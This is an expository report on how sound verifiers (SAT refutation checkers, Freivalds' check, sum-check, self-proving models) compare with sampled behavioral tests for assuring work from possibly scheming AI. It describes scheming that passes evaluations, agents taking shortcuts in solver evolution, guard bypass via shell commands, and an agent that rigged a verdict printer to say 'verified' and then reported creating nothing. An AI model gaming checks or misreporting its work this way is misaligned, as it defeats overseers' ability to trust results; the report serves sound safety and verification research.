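# Sound verifiers and sampled behavioral tests as assurance against adversarial AI

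## What makes a check sound, and what a sampled test shows

A sound verifier is a procedure that accepts a claim only if the claim is true, whoever supplied the evidence for it. A sampled behavioral test runs a system or program on some inputs so that the tester can infer how it behaves on the rest. Both provide assurance, meaning grounds for relying on a system or its work. Programmers have used both on ordinary software for decades. They now matter for artificial intelligence because AI systems produce proofs and programs faster than people can read them, and because some researchers worry that a capable system might try to get bad work accepted. In this report, an adversarial AI system is one that evaluators treat as if it were trying to do this, whether or not it is.

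For example, anyone can confirm that 8,051 is composite, meaning that it is a product of smaller whole numbers, by multiplying 83 by 97. This check is equally reliable whether the factors came from a mathematician, a lucky guess or a program that a fraud wrote. But a thousand correct answers from a factoring program do not prove that its next answer is correct. If the program reports that a large number is prime without supporting evidence, the user can rely only on its record with other numbers.

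### Claims, certificates and verifiers

The statement that 8,051 is composite is a claim. The two factors are a certificate: data that comes with a claim and lets a checker establish that the claim is true. The procedure that multiplies the factors and compares the result with 8,051 is a verifier, or checker. It reads a claim and a certificate, and accepts or rejects. Writing V for the verifier, c for a claim and w for a certificate, soundness is the property that

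for every false claim c and every certificate w, V(c, w) = reject.

A verifier V is complete if, conversely, every true claim c of the kind in question has some certificate w for which V(c, w) = accept.

The words "every certificate" in the definition cover both the certificates that honest people would submit and any that an enemy could devise after reading the verifier's code, however long they studied it. The definition doesn't mention who wrote w, so it assumes nothing about the author's competence or motives. Accepting even one certificate for a false claim makes a verifier unsound, even if no honest user would ever submit that certificate. For example, a verifier for composite numbers has to check that both factors are greater than 1. Without this check, it would accept 1 × 7 as a certificate that 7 is composite, so it would be unsound.

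A useful verifier needs to be both sound and complete, since one that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. The user has to throw away some good work if the verifier is incomplete, and ends up accepting bad work if it is unsound.

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) surveys programs that supply a certificate with each answer. Its opening example uses graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. A graph is bipartite if one can color each point red or blue so that every line joins a red point to a blue one. A conventional program answers only yes or no, without giving the user any evidence. A certifying program also supplies the coloring if the answer is yes, or a closed loop with an odd number of lines if the answer is no. The loop proves the "no" because colors would have to alternate around it, which is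 impossible when the number of lines is odd. Completeness depends on a further theorem, that every non-bipartite graph contains such a loop, but a user who has never heard of the theorem can still rely on a "no" that comes with a loop.

The same quantifiers appear in work on language models. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a student who asks a model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. The model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, but that average doesn't guarantee that this answer is right. The paper proposes training models to prove to a fixed verifier, through a series of queries and replies, that each answer is right. Soundness then means that for every prover, every question and every wrong answer, the verifier accepts with probability at most s, a small number that allows for random choices by the verifier.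 This bound holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power and a description of how the verifier works.

Amit and colleagues do, however, use an average over questions to measure how often a given model convinces the verifier. If the model proves its answer on a fraction β of the questions, it is correct on at least β − s of them. A low β means that the user will see many rejections, but it does not make it easier for a wrong answer to pass.

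All this assumes that the verifier carries out every step exactly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers the case where a person reviews the model's answer and may make mistakes. A theorem about an ideal verifier does not carry over to a fallible reviewer, so any guarantee for the human case has to account for the reviewer's errors.

### What a run of passes shows

Suppose that a system fails on a fraction p of the inputs it will meet in use, and that a tester draws n inputs independently from the same source. The chance that all n pass is (1 − p)^n. A tester who has just seen n passes and no failure wants to know how large p could still be. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would have made so clean a run less than 5% likely. The borderline value satisfies

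(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. So 3,000 tests without a failure put the failure rate below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. The thousand correct factorizations put it below about 0.3%. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

Drug safety relies on the same rule. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes it as the way to set an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in the trials, since its absence there does not show that the drug never causes it.

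The bound is valid but often weak. A failure rate of 0.1% allows a thousand failures in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million clean tests, and budgets rarely allow that many. *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, guesses that a developer probably has the budget to test a model on only 0.1% as many inputs as it will meet in deployment. At that ratio, a system that gets 3 million uses after release gets 3,000 tests before it. If the system fails once in 100,000 uses, it will pass every test about 97% of the time and then fail about 30 times in deployment, so a clean result gives little assurance when one of those failures could be catastrophic.

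Some safety evaluations use far fewer samples than that. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that when evaluators tried each prompt three times on each model, 81.7% of the prompt–model pairs showed no failures. Even for a model with an observed failure rate of 31.9%, roughly two-thirds of the prompts showed none. Three passes rule out very little, because a prompt that fails 63% of the time will still pass three times in a row about one time in twenty.

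The 3/n bound assumes that the tests are drawn from the same distribution as real use and that the system behaves the same way in both.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses test inputs drawn independently from a fixed distribution of real tasks to bound the chance that the next use will bring a kind of failure no test has yet shown. This is much like estimating the chance that the next animal a naturalist sees will belong to a new species. The bound remains valid when the developer decides when to stop testing by watching the results, which is generally not true of a bound for a fixed number of tests. It also extends to tests drawn from a different distribution, provided that the shift is known. But Li and colleagues note that nobody can fix a useful bound of this kind before seeing any data, because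 for any number of tests, a system's failures could be spread over so many rare kinds that nearly all of them stay hidden.

Better sampling does not justify the assumption that a system behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. A sorting routine normally satisfies this assumption because nothing in its code depends on whether anyone is testing, but a system that can recognize a test, as some AI models can, might behave differently during one. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, shows that no finite assessment can rule out an adversary that behaves normally until the assessor certifies the system and only then acts.

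### Scheming, and why assurance may assume it

Scheming means behaving well when watched in order to pursue other aims later. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, defines it in *We Need a Science of Scheming* (2026) as "covertly pursuing unintended and misaligned goals" and adds that a sufficiently capable schemer passes evaluations. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) compares it to a stock trader who breaks the law and covers their tracks. A trader who is good at this earns more than an honest one and looks just as lawful from outside.

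Good test results can mean either that training removed a bad tendency or that the model learned to hide it better. OpenAI trained its o3 model against covert actions, such as withholding information relevant to a task, and the rate of such actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, which fits either explanation. Apollo Research reported in a July 2026 entry of *Scheming research* that visible misbehavior was dropping in frontier models, and asked whether the models were becoming aligned or only getting better at whatever they believe their grader rewards.

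None of this shows that any particular model schemes. In September 2025 OpenAI said it had no evidence that the models then in use could suddenly begin seriously harmful scheming, and in January 2026 Apollo Research wrote that there was no scientific consensus on how likely advanced systems are to scheme. Assurance can still assume an adversary, just as an auditor can ask for receipts without accusing anyone of theft. A method that works whether or not a model schemes is useful when nobody knows how likely scheming is.

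Assuming that the AI is adversarial does not weaken a sound verifier, because "every certificate" already includes the ones a schemer would write. It does weaken a sampled test, because the 3/n bound depends on the system behaving the same way in tests and in use, and we can no longer assume that. The bound still applies to failures that don't depend on whether the system is being observed, so 3,000 clean passes remain decent evidence against ordinary bugs. Sampled tests can also expose a careless schemer. Redwood Research thinks it plausible that behavioral tests could give strong evidence that a model is scheming, but doubts that they could give very strong evidence that it is not.

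### Where a sound check can still mislead

A sound verifier accepts only true claims. Soundness doesn't guarantee that the claim is the one the user cared about, or that the verifier on the user's machine is the one that was proved sound.

The specification is the formal statement of what a proof about a piece of work must establish. McConnell and colleagues use sorting to show how a specification can go wrong. A verifier for sorting must check that the output is in order and that it contains the same items as the input. If it checked only the order, it would accept an empty list as the sorted form of any input, yet still be sound for the claim "this list is in order". An honest programmer would keep the items without being told to, but an adversary can ignore any requirement that the specification leaves to common sense.

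Such gaps are easy to miss. Mehlhorn and Näher, two of the survey's contributors, began building LEDA, a library of algorithms, in 1989. When they later wrote checkers for it, they found hidden assumptions in their own specifications. One early program, for example, assumed that the graph had no isolated points. Nobody can write a checker for a problem that can't be defined rigorously.

The trusted base is everything that must be correct to guarantee that an accepted claim is true: the checker, the compiler that translates it, the hardware that runs it and the logic behind it. A flaw in any of these can make the checker accept a false claim. The Pentium bug of the 1990s, for example, was a hardware flaw that made an Intel processor return wrong results for certain divisions.

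The best defense is to keep the trusted base small. LEDA's program for finding maximum matchings, which pair up as many points of a graph as possible, has 280 lines of code, and its checker has 26. The program that decides whether a graph can be drawn in the plane without crossings has 900 lines, and its checkers have 130 in total. People can read code as short as these checkers carefully, and can often formally prove it correct. The complicated program can then be obscure, because trust in a checked answer doesn't depend on that program being correct.

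The checker also has to use the original input. A program that can alter its input might substitute an easier problem and supply a valid certificate for that one. McConnell and colleagues therefore recommend that the checker keep a private copy of the input, or else prevent or monitor changes to it.

### Checking the work and judging its maker

McConnell and colleagues stress that an accepted certificate shows the program worked correctly on this input, but leaves open how it behaves on others. They also point out that if someone has tampered with the program and its output still passes the check, the user gets a correct result and "neither notices nor cares" about the tampering. This matters more for AI than for the bugs they had in mind.

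When a verifier accepts an answer, that is no evidence of the AI system's good faith, because a scheming system could submit a thousand valid proofs while it waits for a task that doesn't require one. Rejection is no proof of bad faith either, since the answer may be wrong because of an ordinary bug, or it may be right and only the certificate faulty. A sampled test is meant to predict what the system will do next, which certificates don't address. Someone relying on the system's advice about a negotiation, for example, has no certificate to check and needs such a prediction, even an uncertain one.

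A program is both a piece of work and something that behaves. If an AI system writes a sorting routine, the developer can run it on a few hundred lists, which is a sampled test, or ask for a proof that it meets its specification on every list. The proof applies only to that routine, so the next one the AI system writes will need its own.

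## Checking an untrusted solver's certificate

The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. The formula is a list of clauses, and a solution has to make every clause true. Each clause joins variables or their negations with "or". Engineers use programs called SAT solvers to check hardware and software. For example, they can encode "this circuit gives a wrong output on some input" as a formula. If the formula has no solution, the circuit never gives a wrong output.

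When a solver answers "satisfiable", it prints the solution, which anyone can check by substituting it into the clauses. An "unsatisfiable" answer can't be checked this way, because it is a claim about all 2^n assignments to n variables. It is often the answer that matters most, because it means "no bug" or "no attack".

Random sampling would almost certainly miss a rare solution. Suppose a formula with 100 variables has exactly one solution, and a tester tries a million random assignments. The chance of finding the solution is about 10^6/2^100, or roughly 10^−24. After a million failures, the 3/n rule validly gives 95% confidence that at most about three in a million assignments are solutions, but that bound still allows about 4 × 10^24 solutions.

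### A refutation, line by line

Take a formula with four clauses:

- (1) a or b
- (2) a or not b
- (3) not a or b
- (4) not a or not b

A certificate of unsatisfiability, or refutation, lists new clauses that follow from the earlier ones. It ends with the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy. Each new clause comes with a hint, which names the earlier clauses that the checker should read, in order. Two lines are enough for this formula:

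- (5) a, with the hint 1, 2
- (6) the empty clause, with the hint 5, 3, 4

At line 5, the checker assumes that the new clause is false, so a is false. Clause 1 can then be true only if b is true, so the checker sets b to true. Both parts of clause 2 are now false. So a must be true in any solution, and the checker adds clause 5 to the list.

The new clause at line 6 is empty, so the checker has nothing to assume. Clause 5 makes a true, clause 3 then makes b true, and those values make clause 4 false. This contradiction doesn't depend on any assumption, so the formula has no solution and the checker accepts the certificate.

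The checker never has to search. If all but one of the literals in the clause named by a hint are false, the checker makes the remaining literal true. If all are false, it has found the contradiction. If neither is the case, it rejects the certificate.

Now suppose someone submits the same certificate for the first three clauses alone, which have the solution "a and b are both true". Line 5 still passes, as it should. At line 6 the checker sets a and b to true and runs out of clauses without reaching a contradiction, so it rejects the certificate. No other certificate of this kind would work either, because any solution of the formula also satisfies every line that passes, and nothing satisfies the empty clause.

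### Why competitions came to require proofs

Solvers are complicated programs, and they used to make mistakes. Brummayer, Lonsing and Biere fuzz-tested solvers by feeding them large numbers of generated inputs, and found crashes, invalid solutions and wrong answers (*Automated Testing and Debugging of SAT and QBF Solvers*, 2010). Heule, Hunt and Wetzler pointed to discrepancies even among competition winners (*Efficient and Verified Checking of Unsatisfiability Proofs*, 2013).

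Nordström explains in *Proofs, Proof Logging, Trust, and Certification* (2021) that more testing could not establish that a solver was correct, and that proving a whole solver correct was mostly beyond the techniques of the time. The remaining option was for solvers to supply certificates.

Researchers had been asking for checkable "no" answers since 2005, but according to *Some thoughts about benchmarks for NMR* (2014), very few solver designers provided them until 2013, when a simpler format required only a few extra lines of code. Older formats required the solver to spell out every inference. SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2020) explains that the organizers of the annual SAT Competition dropped these formats because the proofs were too complicated to produce and took too much space.

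DRAT, the format that replaced them, lets the solver write down each clause as it learns it, without hints. It also allows some clauses that do not follow from the formula. These may rule out some solutions, but they cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. Solvers use them to exploit symmetry. For example, if two colors are interchangeable, the solver may fix the color of one item.

DRAT proofs are easy for the solver to produce but hard to check, because the checker has to find the relevant clauses itself and may work through thousands for a single line. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues, 2016) introduced LRAT, which adds hints that identify these clauses. With 1 for a and 2 for b, the refutation above becomes the LRAT lines "5 1 0 1 2 0" and "6 0 5 3 4 0", where each zero ends a list.

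An ordinary, unproved program can find the hints. The team then wrote two small LRAT checkers and proved them sound in Coq (now called Rocq) and ACL2, which are software for writing proofs that a machine checks. The Coq theorem has the form

for every formula c and every oracle O, if refute(c, O) = true, then c is unsatisfiable.

The oracle is whatever supplies the certificate, including the unproved program that finds the hints, so this is soundness as defined earlier.

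The SAT Competition began requiring certificates in its tracks for unsatisfiable formulas in 2013. *Proof Generation for CDCL Solvers Using Gauss-Jordan Elimination* (2023) reports that since 2016, an "unsatisfiable" answer in the main track has earned credit only if its proof passed a checker. One wrong answer or certificate now disqualifies a solver under the competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*. *Certified MaxSAT Preprocessing* (2024) credits the proof requirement with essentially ending wrong results from SAT solvers. The best solvers for MaxSAT, a related optimization problem, still sometimes gave wrong answers.

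Requiring proofs can reduce a solver's performance. Most solvers in 2023 switched off a technique called parity reasoning when they had to produce proofs, because they couldn't certify it. The German university KIT (2026) entered its parallel solver Mallob in that year's competition, along with a variant that checks proofs in real time. The variant was significantly weaker, but it also used different core solvers, so checking may account for only part of the difference.

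### What a 200-terabyte proof costs

A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) showed that one can color each whole number from 1 to 7,824 red or blue so that no triple is all one color, but that this is impossible for the numbers from 1 to 7,825.

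Their formula has one variable for each number and two clauses for each triple, one to forbid all red and one to forbid all blue. A computer can check a coloring of the first 7,824 numbers in about a second. To show that no coloring of 7,825 exists, the team split the problem into a million cases and ran 800 processor cores for about two days. The DRAT proof took up almost 200 terabytes. The team describes such proofs as "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view, but a program can check them without anyone understanding them.

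Even compressed, the proof filled 14 terabytes. The team instead published a 68-gigabyte file of the case splits. Anyone could use it to regenerate the proof in about 13,000 CPU hours and check it in another 16,000. Solving the problem had taken about 35,000 CPU hours.

A formally verified check took far more computation at the time. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports spending 508 CPU days regenerating the proof and another 871 adding hints, which expanded it from 175 to 389 terabytes. The verified checker then ran for 2,608 CPU days, about five times as long as regenerating the proof, but never used more than 67 megabytes of memory. A huge certificate takes a lot of time and storage to check, but it doesn't make the checker larger or harder to trust.

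Checking has since become much faster. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) reports that LRAT checking is now faster than solving with CaDiCaL, a leading solver. Szeider (2026), in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*, also avoids storing the certificate by checking it while the solver is still writing it. Szeider tested this on the theorem that any 30 points in the plane, no three on a line, include six that form an empty convex hexagon. The solvers produced 174 terabytes of certificates for 312,418 cases, and the checker accepted all of them without saving any to disk. Szeider estimates that checking took about 21% as much processor time as solving.

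Szeider classifies the solver and everything it writes as adversarial, meaning a fault there could at most stop the check. Lean's compiler is part of the trusted base. To test this classification, Szeider planted 13 faults in certificates and in saved checker states, and every one stopped the check.

However, throwing the certificate away can make mistakes hard to repair. An early version of the tool recorded the hexagon results in a form that Lean cannot consistently combine, so Szeider does not claim the final theorem, and repairing the record would mean solving everything again. Keeping a certificate available is also difficult. By August 2026, the link to the 68-gigabyte Pythagorean file no longer worked.

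Even with better formats, certificates must become enormous in the worst case unless the problem classes NP and coNP are equal, as Czerner, Esparza and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT*.

### A certificate that nothing better exists

"This is the best plan" is also a claim about everything the solver did not choose. Suppose that a workshop makes x tables and y chairs a day and earns 3 on each table and 2 on each chair. It can make at most four pieces in total and at most three tables:

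x + y ≤ 4 and x ≤ 3.

A solver reports that the best plan is three tables and one chair, which earns 11. Its certificate consists of two multipliers, 2 for the limit on pieces and 1 for the limit on tables. The checker multiplies each limit by its number and adds the results:

2(x + y) + x ≤ 2·4 + 3, so 3x + 2y ≤ 11.

The left side equals the workshop's earnings, so no plan can earn more than 11. The checker also confirms that the proposed plan obeys both limits and earns 11, which proves that the plan is optimal. The multipliers solve the dual problem. Every linear problem with an optimum has such a certificate, so this method is complete as well as sound.

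If the quantities must be whole numbers, multipliers alone may not be enough to certify an answer, and solvers then need longer proofs. Solvers in the 2026 Pseudo-Boolean Competition, which covers problems with yes-or-no variables, generated more than 5 terabytes of proofs, according to CRIL (2026), a French computer science laboratory.

### AI agents that write the checkers

An AI system can safely write or rewrite a solver if a checker examines every answer. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) had AI agents modify SAT solvers over 70 rounds. The test harness checked every solution and every proof of unsatisfiability, and discarded four versions that failed these or other functional checks. In earlier trials without fixed rules, the agents tried shortcuts such as stopping early and guessing that a formula was satisfiable. The best final solver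 solved 347 problems from the 2025 competition, while that year's winner solved 334 on the same machines.

The checker is harder to delegate, because a flaw there can let false claims through. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) describes a "verification farm" in which AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the checkers as well as all the theories and proofs behind them. No human reviewed the code or the proofs. In Philipp's threat model, agents may make mistakes or game their objectives, and the design must hold even if an agent acts like an adversary rewarded for a passing verdict.

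The project began because a bug in a solver can make a program verifier accept an incorrect program. Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, translates a program and its specification into SMT queries, which extend SAT with arithmetic and other theories, and sends them to a solver called z3. If z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for every query, Verus accepts the program. But z3 has had dozens of soundness bugs, so an agent rewarded when Verus accepts its program could look for another instead of writing a correct program.

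In the farm, a human decides what to build. For each certificate format, agents write a specification, a checker and a soundness proof in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, which generates a runnable program from the checker. Other agents write a faster checker in Rust and use Verus to prove it correct against a line-by-line copy of the Isabelle definitions. Most formats have two checkers, and when both run, a false certificate has to get past both. The human reviews each specification, and software guards then block the implementing agents from editing it. A manifest lists everything that users still have to trust, and a separate agent reruns all the tests from a clean state.

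This leaves a circular dependency, because Verus relies on z3 to verify the Rust checkers. To remove it, the agents modified z3 to write a certificate for each "unsatisfiable" answer. The certificates combine LRAT-style hints with steps for other kinds of reasoning, including multipliers like those in the workshop example. The farm's own checkers then check the answers Verus used. Another tool checks that each query matches the last intermediate form of the program inside Verus.

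The farm certified all 3,726 queries from 20 Rust packages, including the three Rust checkers themselves, on one laptop. This took about as long as Verus's own verification. Both checkers for answer-set programming, a way of stating search and optimization problems as rules, accepted 15,662 proofs out of 15,693 runs. The Rust LRAT checker matched the speed of the fastest unverified one on a single thread.

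The agents wrote 44,653 lines of Isabelle and 87,245 lines of Rust for the checkers. The human had to review about 5,100 lines of specifications and their Verus copies. The Isabelle specification for LRAT is only 26 lines long.

The project also found soundness bugs in established tools. A widely used LRAT checker accepted the empty clause with no hints, so it "verified" that a satisfiable formula had no solution. Another checker, drat-trim, read the number −010 as −8, because a leading zero marks base 8 in some programming languages. An honest solver has no reason to write either input, but an adversary could. A new SMT solver, Sundance, ignored commands that withdraw assumptions and produced valid proofs about the wrong problem. The farm's LRAT checker correctly accepted one of these proofs, because it had received only the formula Sundance generated, not the original problem.

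### Where the farm leaked

Philipp first asked AI agents to attack the farm, but the agents' safety guardrails made them refuse or stop. The team then ran a fixed catalog of planted defects through the farm's checks. The checkers rejected all five false LRAT certificates, and the translation check stopped all 39 attacks on it. But the attacks revealed six gaps in the tools that police the agents' work. For example, a guard stopped agents from changing a frozen specification with an editor but not with a shell command.

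Before the guardrails stopped the trial, one attacking agent altered the function that prints the verdict so that, under a certain setting, the program printed "verified" for a rejected proof. The soundness proof did not cover the printing, and the altered program still passed verification. In its final report, the agent said it had created nothing.

After repairs, the farm stopped every planted defect, but this doesn't show whether it would stop attacks nobody thought to plant. The guards still run under the same operating-system account as the agents, so an agent that tried to disable them might succeed.

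The agents' own tests were a poor guide to correctness. The translation check reported full success through six rounds of review, four of which found real faults. In one round, a reviewing agent built an input that two programs read differently, and the farm certified a false result. In another part of the farm, the agents' tests missed 15 of 18 deliberate changes to a parser, three of which could have led to false acceptances. The agents added 101 tests that now catch all 18. Nearly all the agents used the same model, so a reviewer may miss the same faults as the author.

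Users still have to trust Isabelle's kernel (the small part that alone accepts or rejects proofs), the compilers, several parsers, the code that prints verdicts and human judgment of the specifications. They also have to trust the part of Verus that reads Rust, where Philipp knows of three bugs that let an ordinary program "prove" a false statement. The farm would certify the resulting queries. The farm's own checkers avoid the affected features, and a checker that doesn't depend on Verus also has to accept each certificate. None of the 20 packages came from outside the project, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how much other Rust code the farm could handle.

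The specifications also allow some sabotage. The LRAT theorem guarantees only that an accepted certificate proves unsatisfiability. A checker that rejected valid proofs on a secret signal, or copied its input to an outsider, would still satisfy the theorem. Philipp did not build such a checker, and concludes that only a person reviewing the specification could fix this, for example by also requiring a proof of completeness.

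## Random checks that remain sound

Random checks can be sound, so randomness isn't what makes sampled behavioral tests weak against an adversary. The SAT checkers described above read every line of a certificate, but other verifiers choose at random what to examine and do far less work than a full check. They are sound except for a chance of error that the user can make as small as they like.

### Freivalds' check

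Suppose that an untrusted program multiplies two 1000 × 1000 matrices, A and B, and reports the product C. Each of the million entries in C is a sum of 1,000 products, so recomputing them all by the standard method takes a billion multiplications. The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much cheaper check. The verifier tosses a coin 1,000 times to get a column r of zeros and ones, and compares

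A(Br) with Cr.

The verifier multiplies B by r and then A by the result, which gives A(Br) without multiplying A by B. It then multiplies C by r and compares the two results. If C = AB, they agree for every r. If C contains any error, the round catches it with probability at least one half. Each of the three products takes a million multiplications, so one round takes about 3 million. Twenty rounds with fresh coin tosses take 60 million and miss an error with probability at most 1/2^20, less than one in a million.

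The same 3 million multiplications are enough to recompute 3,000 entries of C. If only one entry is wrong, a random choice of 3,000 includes it with probability 0.3%. With 60 million multiplications, the probability rises to only 6%.

The one-half bound has a short proof. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has some nonzero entry d, say in row i and column j. Entry i of Dr is then

d · r_j + (terms that do not involve r_j).

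Suppose the verifier tosses the coin for r_j last. By then the other terms add up to a fixed number. Changing r_j from 0 to 1 changes the total by d, which isn't zero, so at most one of the two values makes the total zero. The total is therefore nonzero with probability at least one half, and whenever the total is nonzero, A(Br) and Cr differ.

Multiplying C by r adds up a random selection of about half of C's columns. A single wrong entry makes the sum wrong whenever its column is included, which happens with probability one half.

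### What the bound requires

The bound holds for accidental and deliberate errors alike, provided that three conditions are met:

- The program fixes C before the verifier chooses r.
- The program cannot predict r.
- An error anywhere in C can change the outcome of the check.

A program that had access to r in advance could put its error in a column where r has a zero, and the check would pass every time. The program could get r by seeing it early or by working it out from a badly designed random number generator, so the generator is part of the trusted base. Recomputing 3,000 random entries can miss an error even if the program fixed C first and could not predict the choice, because errors in the other 997,000 entries don't affect the result. A test suite has the same weakness, since it cannot detect a bug that affects only untested inputs.

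Behavioral tests of an AI system usually fail the first condition too. Nothing commits the system to behave later as it did in the test, and the 3/n bound depends on it doing so.

### Spreading an error out

An error in one place is hard to find by sampling, but a suitable encoding can spread it over nearly the whole of the data. Suppose that two people hold files of a million numbers each and want to know whether the files are identical. Each treats the numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial,

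f(x) = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + …,

and does all arithmetic modulo a prime p near 2^61, keeping only remainders after division by p. If the files differ in even one number, the two polynomials differ. Their difference has degree below a million, so it is zero at fewer than a million points. At a random x the two values therefore agree with probability less than 10^6/2^61, or under one in a trillion. One person can send a random x and the value there, and the other can compare. Georgetown University's *Lecture 3* presents this method alongside Freivalds' check. As *SUMCHECK Quickie* (2023) puts it, two low-degree polynomials over a large field "are either identical or different almost everywhere".

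Proofs can be encoded in a similar way. According to *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023), any proof can be converted into a longer one that a verifier can check by reading a small number of randomly chosen bits. That number grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of steps in the original proof. A flaw in one line of the original affects a large share of the possible checks on the encoded version.

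### The sum-check protocol

In an interactive proof, the verifier asks the prover randomly chosen questions over several rounds. According to MIT lecture notes, proofs had been lists of formulas since Euclid, until Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in the mid-1980s. One of the main examples, the sum-check protocol, lets a verifier confirm the sum of a huge number of terms without adding them up.

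Take the polynomial g(x, y) = 2xy + x + 3, with arithmetic modulo 101. The prover claims that the values of g at the four points where x and y are each 0 or 1 add up to 16. (They are 3, 3, 4 and 6.) The protocol then runs as follows:

1. The prover sends the line 4x + 6 and claims that it equals g(x, 0) + g(x, 1). The verifier checks that the values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total: 6 + 10 = 16.
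2. The verifier picks a random x, say 5. The line has the value 26 there, so the prover now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 26.
3. The prover sends the line 10y + 8 and claims that it equals g(5, y). The verifier checks that 8 + 18 = 26.
4. The verifier picks a random y, say 7, where the second line has the value 78. It computes g(5, 7) for itself, gets 70 + 5 + 3 = 78, and accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims a total of 17. The true line gives 16, so the prover has to send a different one, such as 5x + 6. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so the false line has the right value for at most one of the 101 possible choices of x. At x = 5 it gives 31 where the true value is 26, so the prover has to defend another false claim in the next round. In the last step the verifier computes g itself and rejects the claim if it is still false. The prover escapes only if one of the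 two random choices is a point where the true and false lines meet, which has a probability of at most 2/101.

The order of the steps is essential because a prover that knew the verifier would pick 5 could send 60x + 29. Modulo 101, the values of this line at 0 and 1 add up to 17, and its value at 5 is 26, so the prover could follow the rest of the protocol honestly and the verifier would accept the false total.

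If g has v variables, each appearing to a power of at most d, the chance that the verifier accepts a false sum is at most vd/p. A larger prime p makes this chance negligible, even if the prover has unlimited computing power. With 40 variables, the sum has more than a trillion terms, but the protocol takes only 40 rounds. As a16z crypto's *The Sum-check Protocol* explains, the verifier evaluates g at one random point instead of at every input in the sum.

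### Models that prove their own answers

In 2024, Amit and colleagues tested their proposal for self-proving models on greatest common divisors. For 84 and 30 the answer is 6, and the certificate is the pair of multipliers −1 and 3, which give 3 × 30 − 84 = 6. The verifier checks this equation and that 6 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides 3 × 30 − 84, so no common divisor is larger than 6.

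Their model had 6.3 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards. After ordinary training, it answered correctly 99.8% of the time but could not prove its answers. After training on transcripts of proofs that the verifier had accepted, it proved 60.3% of them. Further training that rewarded acceptance raised this to 78.3%. Training on transcripts that included the intermediate steps worked best, with 96.0% of answers proved. The share of correct answers dropped slightly, to just under 99%.

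Someone has to write the verifier for this method, which is easy for common divisors and impossible for many other tasks. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) uses trained models as verifiers instead. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes this line of work as the study of when the equilibria of a game between prover and verifier correspond to valid proof systems. A guarantee that holds at equilibrium is weaker than soundness for a fixed verifier, because a real training run may never reach the equilibrium.

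Another difficulty is that classical interactive proofs don't apply when correctness depends on human judgment, because nobody can write that judgment down as a polynomial or a program. For example, when an AI system drafts a long contract, only an expert can say whether each passage is right. An older proposal for such cases is debate, in which two AI models argue opposite sides before a human judge. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful, and look for proofs that need only one model.

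Barbara, Chiesa and Guan showed that no such proof system works efficiently for every computation that consults an outside judge. If the final answer depends on every judgment being right, the verifier has to check them all. But if the answer stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the judgments are wrong, Chen and colleagues show that random checks suffice, and the number needed grows roughly as 1/ε. With ε at 1%, a prover has to falsify more than 1% of the judgments to change the answer, and 500 random checks would miss all the false ones less than 1% of the time. The full protocol also makes the prover show that it asked the judge the right questions.

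This guarantee holds against an adversary, but it depends on the task. One bad clause can ruin a contract, so a contract can't tolerate a single serious error unless someone designs it to. Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people and taking the majority answer, which protects against a few mistaken reviewers but not against a clause that fools most of them.

### Proving which model answered

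Someone who prompts a hosted language model sees only the reply. The provider might have used a cheaper model, or an intruder might have altered the text. A cryptographic proof of inference shows that a particular model produced that text from that prompt.

The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The commitment is a short fingerprint that the provider cannot later match to different weights. For each request, the provider runs the model, commits to the intermediate results in encoded form, and proves that every step follows from the one before. Much of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, which suits the sum-check protocol well.

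Clients can't stay online to ask random questions, so the provider generates them with a hash function, which scrambles any data into a short string that looks random. The provider hashes everything it has sent so far and treats the result as the verifier's next question. It can't pick the question first, because changing the data changes the hash. But it can keep altering the data until it gets a question it can answer while cheating. If that works only once in 2^100 attempts, cheating is infeasible in practice, but only because nobody has enough computing power to try that many times.

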